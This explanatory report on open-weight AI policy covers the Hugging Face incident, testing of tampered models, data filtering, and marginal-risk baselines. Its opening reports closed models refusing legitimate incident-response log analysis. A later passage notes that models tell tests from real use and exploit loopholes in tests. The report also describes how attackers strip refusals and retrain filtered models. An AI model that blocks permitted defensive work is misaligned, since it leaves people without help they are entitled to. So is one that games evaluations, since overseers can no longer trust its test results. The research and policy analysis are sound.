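Hugging Face first asked leading closed models to help it read the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

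The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched, in hours instead of the usual days. Running it locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

People drew different lessons from this. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". The Sacks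 and Delangue quotations come from Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

The Hugging Face case is evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights, but it offers little support for models without guardrails. Hugging Face identifies the copy it used as Z.ai's own upload and doesn't mention altering it, so the model presumably still had whatever refusals Z.ai had trained into it. Axios describes the analysis as running "without safety restrictions", but moving a model to private machines removes only the provider's filters and monitoring. If anything, the case weakens the claim that security work requires a model without refusals, at least for reading logs. The claim might still hold for writing attack code to test a system.

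Closed developers could also have met much of this need. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme beforehand, it might have been able to use a closed model to read the log, but it would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company during an emergency.

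The attack supports Sanfilippo, since the intruder came from inside a closed laboratory and a ban on open weights would not have stopped it. It also shows what capable models can do when their guardrails are down. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software of its public product could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards, but the result suggests that guardrails matter a great deal for models this capable. After the intrusion, OpenAI could still deactivate and encrypt the research model because it had never published the weights. The company predicts that open models will "soon reach comparable capabilities". That forecast suits a seller of closed models, but it is plausible because open models usually trail closed ones in hacking skill by only a short time.

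### US policy on open weights

In 2023, President Biden ordered a review of models with widely available weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. The NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions at that time nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with warning signs agreed in advance, and be ready to act. Defenders of open release often cite the finding against immediate restrictions, but the advice to keep monitoring the risks was just as important a part of the report.

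President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them. Some monitoring continued, including the Commerce Department's tests of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026.

The Decoder reports that after the summer's lobbying the administration dropped its plans for harsh measures against Chinese models, at least for a time, and turned to making American ones more competitive. In August the White House prepared a voluntary review of advanced models that exempted open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption reportedly covers open-weight models made by American companies, and the White House had no plans to publish the review framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from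 US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

The exemption is odd from a safety point of view because it excuses open models from review even though nobody can withdraw them if something goes wrong, while the government invites developers to submit closed models, which they can withdraw. Reviewing a closed model reveals little about a weaker open model from another developer, and less about what happens when people remove that model's refusals. This undercuts the possible defence that an open model usually trails closed ones that have already gone through review.

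Congress has concentrated on where models come from. A House bill, introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Zhou reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from a list of Chinese companies, or models that others derive from them by fine-tuning or compression. The Senate's ban would cover a copy of an Alibaba model with its guardrails removed, but not a similar copy of a Meta or Google model. Neither bill had become law by mid-October.

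In November the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It had still not restricted the models themselves. A White House official told Reuters on November 24 that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight AI, The Straits Times reports. Two Republican committee chairs wanted the administration to ban Chinese models from government work and give American open-weight developers more computing power.

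Chinese policy may affect the supply of open-weight models more than American policy does. In October, China proposed export controls that could cover models that have at least two trillion weights or rank in the world's top ten, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. If the final rules require a licence to publish such weights, the strongest open-weight models could stop appearing regardless of American policy.

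## The view that developers must answer for what they release

Other researchers and companies think responsibility should start with the organisation that trains a model and publishes its weights. On this view, the developer should judge a model by what people can do with it after changing it, and should test for that before release. People who hold this view need not want to ban open-weight models or excuse those who modify, host or use them.

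### The grounds for a duty

The argument starts from the fact that developers know what will happen to their models, because modifiers now publish versions without refusals within days of a major release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its own researchers studied what would follow if someone did this to the model. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), cites the "uncensored" versions of other open models.

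Refusals can also disappear by accident. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), notes that fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes can weaken its safety behaviour, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Foreseeing misuse doesn't by itself make a supplier responsible, since carmakers also foresee crashes. But a carmaker can recall a faulty car, while open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. A developer who is unsure about the risk can keep a model closed and still release it later, but can't take the weights back after publishing them. Waiting delays research and products, though the delay stops growing once the developer publishes.

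The developer also can't see how people use the copies, so it may never learn that a release was a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't endorse this view. But the dilemma is worse for open-weight models, because much of the evidence is on private computers.

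Bengio and colleagues also observe that AI developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. A developer gains customers, reputation and influence from a popular open release, while other people suffer most of any harm. Developers therefore have a reason to underestimate the danger, and it is reasonable for everyone else to ask for some proof that they have been careful.

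These grounds all concern the moment just before publication, because until then one organisation can change every future copy of the model, which nobody can do afterwards.

### Amodei's position

The argument also depends on some harms being easier to cause than to prevent. Dario Amodei made this point in a post that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, in reply to the July open letter.

Amodei rejects a ban. He writes that Anthropic has never asked for one and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". American officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open models, but he thinks that would address neither of the dangers he worries about most. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for war or repression. Such a government could train its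 model in secret, so this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes weights. His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argues that banning use by American businesses would not help there either, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He does think open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, because developers lose control of them on release. He proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks. (Alignment here means whether a model reliably behaves as its makers intend.) He also proposes tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation, both aimed mainly at China.

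Amodei agrees with much of the letter. He accepts that open weights widen access, strengthen some kinds of competition and give customers more control. But he doesn't accept its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely.

Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, with widely available materials. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and distributed Covid-19 vaccines. Software is different because a defender who finds a flaw first can sometimes fix it for everyone in days. The letter's signatories drew their main example from hacking, so they and Amodei could both be right about the field they had in mind.

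Amodei has some outside support on biology, though not much. Bengio and colleagues cite one study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. They also say that the balance between attack and defence can shift unpredictably, and that tools for finding software flaws help both attackers and defenders.

Amodei wants testing to settle such questions, but a test before release can show only what a model is able to do. Whether defenders would gain more than attackers also depends on things outside the model, such as how fast hospitals, vaccine makers and software maintainers respond.

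### Testing the model as others will change it

A developer who accepts this reasoning has to test more than the version it releases. Developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model declined unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues say this method has a "key flaw" because it covers only the released version, which determined attackers can change. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise says that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

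To meet that standard, OpenAI's researchers modified the model as an attacker might. They removed its refusals, which lowered its scores on general tests little or not at all, and then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI found the results reassuring enough to publish the weights.

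Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, produced by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They say a developer can assess a closed model as it will run, with its filters and monitoring in place, but should assess an open model by the most that a well-resourced team could get out of its weights. They therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

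They assume such a strong opponent because one professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do it themselves.

Events in 2025 show why the threshold might need to differ for open models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each could not rule out that a new model might help someone create a biological weapon. They released the models with stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The developer of an open model with the same test result could not rely on any of those measures after release.

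Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights in full if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has stripped of refusals or trained to cause harm. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer restricts or staggers the release. If the model crosses a red line, such as one on biological threats or cyberattacks, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

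Few developers have reported tests in which they tampered with their own models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded models released in 2025, each from a different organisation, and found results from such tests only for gpt-oss. They note that other companies may have run these tests without reporting them. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

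Even careful testing of this kind has limits. Tests can prove that a danger exists but can't rule one out, because a different attack might succeed where others failed. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Casper and colleagues note that modest further training and longer reasoning have already lifted some models well above their advertised abilities. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

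### Filtering the training data

A developer's duty also depends on what the developer is able to do. If a developer could do nothing to make an open model safer, the view would amount to demanding that capable models stay closed. A licence that forbids harmful uses does little. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence barred military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. The more serious options are filtering the training data, training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages and training it in removable modules.

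Filtering training data removes text about a dangerous subject before the model learns from it. A model that has only been trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so a little further training can expose it. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of this idea for language models. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

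The filter worked in two stages. A simple program searched every document for a list of specialist terms and kept those with fewer than two, more than 90% of the total. A small AI classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The researchers also tried a stricter version without the classifier, which discarded everything the word search flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

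The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gave 46% correct. So they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

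On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the best suppression methods.

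The study has several limits. The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the researchers had not trained them to hold conversations. The questions test factual knowledge, which may not be enough to do the laboratory work. A filtered model could also answer well when the researchers gave it a relevant scientific abstract, so a model that can search the web may find the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could often find the text without the model, in which case the model adds little. But a model may still help someone who can find a paper but can't understand it.

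Filtering also seems to remove knowledge but not attitudes. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise technical facts come from a small share of documents, which can be removed, while being rude or complying with harmful requests requires no particular knowledge. If they are right, filtering can limit an unguarded model's knowledge but can't stop it from complying.

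Some dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate, since coding skill is one of the main things customers pay for.

### Why filtering seemed to fail in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss too, with little visible effect. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored about the same on general tests but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After they removed the refusals from both, the models did about equally well on biology.

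This is probably because OpenAI filtered far less thoroughly than O'Brien and colleagues did. It reused filters from GPT-4o, an older model, and cut several biology datasets by about half instead of removing them. A model trained on half the textbooks on a subject can still learn most of it, especially if the textbooks overlap. OpenAI's researchers found it reassuring that an attacker might gain little by training the model on more biology, but that would be good news only if the model's existing knowledge were harmless.

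A filter that judges whole documents can also miss short passages in documents that are mostly about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn a skill from such passages. A document filter must either let them through or discard a lot of harmless text with them. The researchers instead filtered individual tokens, trying to keep models from learning medicine while leaving related subjects such as biology intact. They chose medicine because their models were too small to show truly dangerous abilities.

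The gpt-oss result shows that a developer can truthfully report that it filtered its data and still release a model with knowledge of the subject, though it doesn't show that filtering fails in general. Casper and colleagues found that six of the ten widely downloaded models came with some mention of safety-related data selection, and for five of the six it was a paragraph or less. Outsiders can't tell from descriptions this brief how much the filtering achieved.

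### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a finished model. Some methods simulate an attacker during training and reward the model for staying safe under attack. Unlearning methods aim to erase or scramble the model's knowledge of a subject.

These methods have a poor record. Casper and colleagues report that the methods' inventors often describe resistance to thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best hold out for only several hundred steps of further training. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues say that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Methods that hold out longer usually weaken the model's general knowledge and make its writing less fluent.

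The probable reason is that late training leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place and only changes whether the model shows it. Defenses also tend to prepare a model for one narrow kind of attack, but people can alter weights in many ways, including merging two models or compressing one.

Tamper resistance may still be useful when combined with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering alone could not stop models from using dangerous text that a user supplied. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject, did stop them. But none of the defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. The team also tried teaching models false facts about biological threats, but this failed and often made the filtered models score higher on the real questions.

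### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to selected testers, then to the public through a service it controls, and only later as a download. At each stage it can watch for misuse and change its plans, and defenders get time to prepare.

Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to Tse and colleagues. Citing the model's potential for misuse, Z.ai let vetted security partners examine it in controlled settings before widening access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. By September, a company was selling access to a version without guardrails. The delay gave Z.ai and its partners time to learn about the model, but it did not protect the guardrails once the weights were public.

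Vetted testers behave differently from anonymous strangers, so a staged release that begins without incident is weak evidence about what will happen once anyone can download the model. The weights can also leak during early access, as they did with Meta's first LLaMA model.

Casper and colleagues also discuss technical options between closed and open release. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. Or it could encrypt the weights so that users need its permission for each request, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, and leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Neither option is an open release, because users can't run the whole model independently.

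### Training in removable modules

Amodei mentions modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. He is referring to the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed at the company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic.

The method adds small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, the main part learns from it. When it trains on, say, virology papers, the virology module learns from all of them and the main part from only some, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then switch the module off or delete it, and what remains behaves much like a model that never trained on the virology papers.

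The attraction is partly economic. A developer that filters its data but also wants a full version for trusted customers has to train two models. Roland and colleagues produced five versions with different abilities for the cost of training one. A company could sell the complete model to approved laboratories and publish the weights without the dangerous modules, so it would give up less by being careful.

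The researchers tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of up to five billion weights. It removed subjects about as well as filtering did. It did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, which is closer to real conditions. In that test, the model with its modules removed knew about as much about the missing subjects as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The filtered model knew about as much as an ordinary model does after 85%, because unlabelled papers on those subjects had stayed in its training data.

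How well these models resist attack is much less certain. Roland and colleagues tried to restore each missing subject with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a stronger attacker to recover at least part of what they removed. They don't know whether the method works in the largest models, or whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would blur the separation. The method also can't cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily, which again makes hacking harder to deal with than virology.

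### Why safeguards can only raise the cost

Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". This is because anyone who has the weights can continue the training that produced them. Filtering the training data can leave a model without knowledge of a subject, but the model is still good at learning, so an attacker can teach it that subject. At best, filtering forces the attacker to spend as much as it would have cost to teach the subject in the first place, which for one narrow subject is a tiny part of the cost of building the model.

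The reported costs of undoing data filtering are small so far. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing. They also tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of language, which developers usually publish openly, by removing viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only about a third as much skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations as the unfiltered ones, and lost almost nothing on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost skill, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model.

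O'Brien and colleagues agree that their 10,000 steps are "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They hope the difficulty of finding good training text will be a bigger obstacle for attackers. The biology questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Anyone who could assemble it would probably need less help from a model. But nobody has measured how much expert material an attacker needs, and for the protein models the missing data was in a public database.

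One attacker can also publish the restored model, so that others don't have to restore it themselves. The safeguard therefore has to deter the most capable person who is willing to share, not just the typical user. It would still stop people who can't find such a copy, and it would delay misuse after each release.

No developer can guarantee that a published model will stay safe, so requiring that guarantee would amount to a ban. But developers can reasonably be required to take care. A developer can test what a modified copy could do, remove the most dangerous knowledge at modest cost, describe what it did, and hold back a model that still fails. Weak safeguards don't excuse a developer, because it can always choose not to publish, and that choice matters more when the safeguards are weaker.

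Taking care before release is also different from paying for harm afterward. In his post, Amodei asks for testing but doesn't discuss who should compensate victims. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes, and they don't offer an answer.

### The burden on small developers

Critics object that required testing would be too expensive for small developers. A company like OpenAI can give a team a large budget to attack its own model, but a university laboratory can't. Many of the benefits of open weights come from small teams, so rules that only big companies can afford to follow would reduce the benefits they are meant to protect.

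Supporters reply that the duty should depend on what the model can do. Amodei welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. Tse and colleagues want only light measures, such as simplified evaluation, for models well below the frontier. Some precautions also need little computing time. Filtering took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, a small addition for any developer able to train a model from scratch.

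This answers most of the objection, but the exemption may be narrower than it sounds. If open models count as dangerous at a lower level of ability, as Tse and colleagues recommend, the threshold moves closer to what smaller developers build. Someone also has to test a model to know whether it falls below the threshold. And a small team that fine-tunes a leading open model could exceed the threshold with little training of its own.

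### Developers who ignore the rules

Another objection is that rules in one country would only move the problem, since a user can download a model from anywhere. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can judge a model too dangerous to open while another publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, beyond the reach of American or European law.

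Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons is possible because an engineered epidemic would also hurt China. The framework by Tse and colleagues is some evidence for his optimism. Z.ai, one of China's leading open-weight developers, helped write it and says developers should treat worst-case tests of modified models as necessary. Tse and colleagues also report that a Chinese national standards committee has called for shared rules between model providers and open-source communities. But these are voluntary commitments and recommendations, and Z.ai gains from looking responsible to foreign customers.

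The objection weakens the practical case for strict national rules more than it weakens developers' duty. If an equally capable model is already available, releasing another adds little danger, and OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss. But every developer can reason the same way, each going slightly further than the last. Tse and colleagues take up a warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these small steps can add up to a large increase in risk even when each release looks acceptable. They want developers to periodically review the total increase, not only the latest step.

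### Anthropic's interest

The remaining objection is about motive. When Anthropic did not sign the open letter, David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei grants that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, but writes that this "has never been my goal".

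Even if a ban is rejected, Anthropic could gain from testing. Its closed models would face the same tests, but it already has the staff to run them. If testers judged open models in their modified form and closed models with their guardrails on, an open model could fail where an equally capable closed one passed. There are good safety reasons to test them differently, but doing so would also help every company that sells closed models.

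Others besides Anthropic support testing modified models. Z.ai, whose business depends on open weights, accepts the case for it. Casper and colleagues, who include a researcher at Hugging Face, call such tests necessary. Özcan and colleagues, who work for a think tank, want safety assurances for powerful open releases before serious harm occurs.

Someone can accept Amodei's case for testing and reject his proposals on chips and distillation. Those proposals would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not those companies publish their weights, and Amodei says that openness is irrelevant to the military danger the proposals mainly address.

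## What marginal risk means and what it is measured against

Weidmann compares unguarded models with a search engine, and Amodei compares open-weight models with closed ones that their developers can monitor. Both comparisons support a claim about how much danger a release adds, but their baselines differ, so two people can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about its marginal risk.

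### Harm with and without the release

Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm in the baseline. To find the expected harm, an analyst lists the possible outcomes over a set period, multiplies the probability of each by the harm it would cause, and adds up the results.

expected harm = sum of (probability of each outcome × harm from that outcome)

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm in the baseline

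If a hypothetical attack would kill 1,000 people and has a 2.0% chance of happening in any year, the expected harm is 20 deaths a year. If publishing a model raises the chance to 2.2%, the expected harm rises to 22 deaths a year, so the marginal risk of the release is two deaths a year.

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for giving AI systems risk budgets, uses the same definition of risk. Under this definition, a model's risk depends on the conditions in which people use it, so the same model could add a lot of risk in one year and almost none two years later. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories of the July letter think this is true of open weights in general.

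The increase in risk should be stated in absolute terms, because a percentage means little unless the reader knows the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Marginal risk compares a world with the models to a world without them. Only one of these ever happens, so analysts have to estimate the other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates baseline numbers for a world without language models, using historical rates, case studies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models change each number. This works best for harms with a long record, such as fraud. It doesn't work the same way for an AI system that escapes human control, which has no baseline without AI.

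Comparing a model with an earlier tool is difficult, but easier than estimating the model's total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are so rare that nobody has good figures for their absolute probability, but researchers can still learn something from the comparison.

### Six steps for assessing a misuse

In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open models, one kind of misuse at a time. They adapted it from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to think through possible attacks.

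1. Identify the threat, including who would carry out the misuse, how they would do it and what resources they would have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People sent fraudulent emails long before language models could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, and a spam filter may stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
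5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse: targeted email fraud, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. They found six of the seven analyses incomplete. Four gave no evidence that open models add risk, which is the fourth step. The study of biological weapons, for example, showed that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but it didn't establish how much risk existed without the model, and the same information was already on the internet.

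Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed. Their finding means only that these studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, not that the models were safe.

The framework also helps explain why researchers kept arguing without addressing the same question. One might show that a model will write a convincing fraudulent email, while another shows that filters catch most such emails. Both can be right, because they did different steps of the same analysis.

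Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people and low for automated searches for software flaws. The second judgement explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions looked reasonable in February 2024. In July 2026, however, Hugging Face's investigators found that closed models refused much of their work while the intruder's models ran with reduced refusals, the reverse of what the first assumption requires. Because the analysis states its assumptions, it is easy to revisit when one of them fails.

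Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their framework. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or consider the downsides of keeping a model closed, so it can't settle by itself whether to publish. It covers known kinds of misuse but not unforeseen dangers. And it can show that several parties, such as model developers and social media platforms, need to act together, but it can't make them do so. The paper also sets aside the possibility of AI systems taking control from people.

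The fourth step also leaves room for disagreement, because analysts can choose what to compare the model with. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with the present world and with hypothetical alternatives, such as the same developer releasing the model as a closed service.

### Four possible baselines

Studies of uplift in biology and hacking usually compare a model with internet searches, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That baseline is useful for measuring what AI adds overall, but it can't show what one release adds when people already have dozens of other models.

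Marginal risk can also be measured against closed models, to show what changes when a developer publishes weights instead of selling access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed version is safe. People can jailbreak closed models, and the more often they succeed, the less risk an open release adds. The comparison therefore depends on how well the closed model's guardrails work in practice.

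The third possible baseline is the set of open-weight models that people can already download. It usually gives the smallest estimate of marginal risk, which makes it attractive to developers. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls it a "slippery slope" to decide each open release by comparing it with the previous one.

The marginal risk of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b depends heavily on the baseline. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had already published open models that did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). On this test, gpt-oss-120b added little to what the other open models offered. Compared with the closed model,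 it could have added much more risk, because it gave people nearly the same ability without the filters and monitoring. Neither comparison shows how much any of these models helps someone who already has a search engine.

An analyst can also fix the baseline at a past date, so that later model releases don't change it. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that would let a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote suggests judging this against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

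Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines into two types. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies were inconsistent about which type they meant. Williams and colleagues also list comparisons with human performance and with a company's own previous model. Tse and colleagues note that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with any baseline.

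### The same release against three baselines

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the answer. The attack from earlier would kill 1,000 people, and with web search alone its chance of happening is 1.0% a year. Closed models raise that chance to 1.5%, the open-weight models already published raise it to 2.0%, and a new open-weight model raises it to 2.2%.

| Baseline | Yearly chance in the baseline | Yearly chance after the release | Added risk | Added deaths expected each year |
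|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.2 points | 12 |
| Web search and closed models | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.7 points | 7 |
| Web search, closed models and existing open-weight models | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.2 points | 2 |

A baseline fixed at a date before modern AI would give the same result as web search, and a later one would fall further down the table.

All three figures are correct, but a careless writer could mislead readers with any of them. Someone who reports that the new model adds 1.2 points blames it for a full point that came from earlier models. A developer that reports 0.2 points is right about its own model, but a reader could easily mistake that figure for the larger danger of open-weight models as a group.

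The right baseline depends on what the decision-maker can change. A developer with one model to release can't withdraw anyone else's, so its decision controls only the 0.2 points. A government writing a rule for every future release can affect the whole series, so it should compare a world with the rule to a world without it. Much of the argument about open weights comes from people treating the developer's question and the government's question as the same.

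### Ten releases that each pass

Suppose a regulator accepts any release that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of the attack. Ten open-weight models come out, and each adds 0.2 points to the chance as it stood just before its release. All ten pass, yet together they raise the chance from 2.0% to 4.0% and double the expected deaths from 20 a year to 40.

This is the "boiling frog" objection, named after the story of a frog that fails to notice the water around it slowly heating up. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and Alaga and Chen both raise it. Measuring the increases in relative terms makes the growth harder to notice. In the example, the first release raises the risk by 10% and the tenth by only about 5%, although all ten add the same number of deaths.

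The example assumes that the increases add up. They could overlap, since a person who already has the ninth model may gain nothing from the tenth. They could also compound. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that two models with different strengths can be more harmful together than either is alone.

Defenders of the marginal approach reply that society can become more resilient and defensive tools can improve. The 2025 report acknowledges that this could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. If better defences stop half of all such attacks by the time of the tenth release, for example, the yearly chance is 2.0%, the same as at the start.

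This reply rebuts the claim that the total must rise, but it is weaker on how much risk the releases added. If the defences would have improved anyway, they would have cut the original 2.0% to 1.0% without the ten releases, so the releases still account for one percentage point, or ten expected deaths a year. The reply fully holds only if the releases themselves helped to produce the defences, as the July letter's signatories expect in hacking.

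The regulator could stop the drift by keeping a fixed baseline alongside the moving one. If it also limited the total increase since the start to one point, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would fail. But this would treat the sixth developer more harshly than the first for an identical model, and it would give every developer a reason to publish before the allowance runs out. It would also achieve little if developers in other countries ignored it. Alaga and Chen more modestly recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they are using, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

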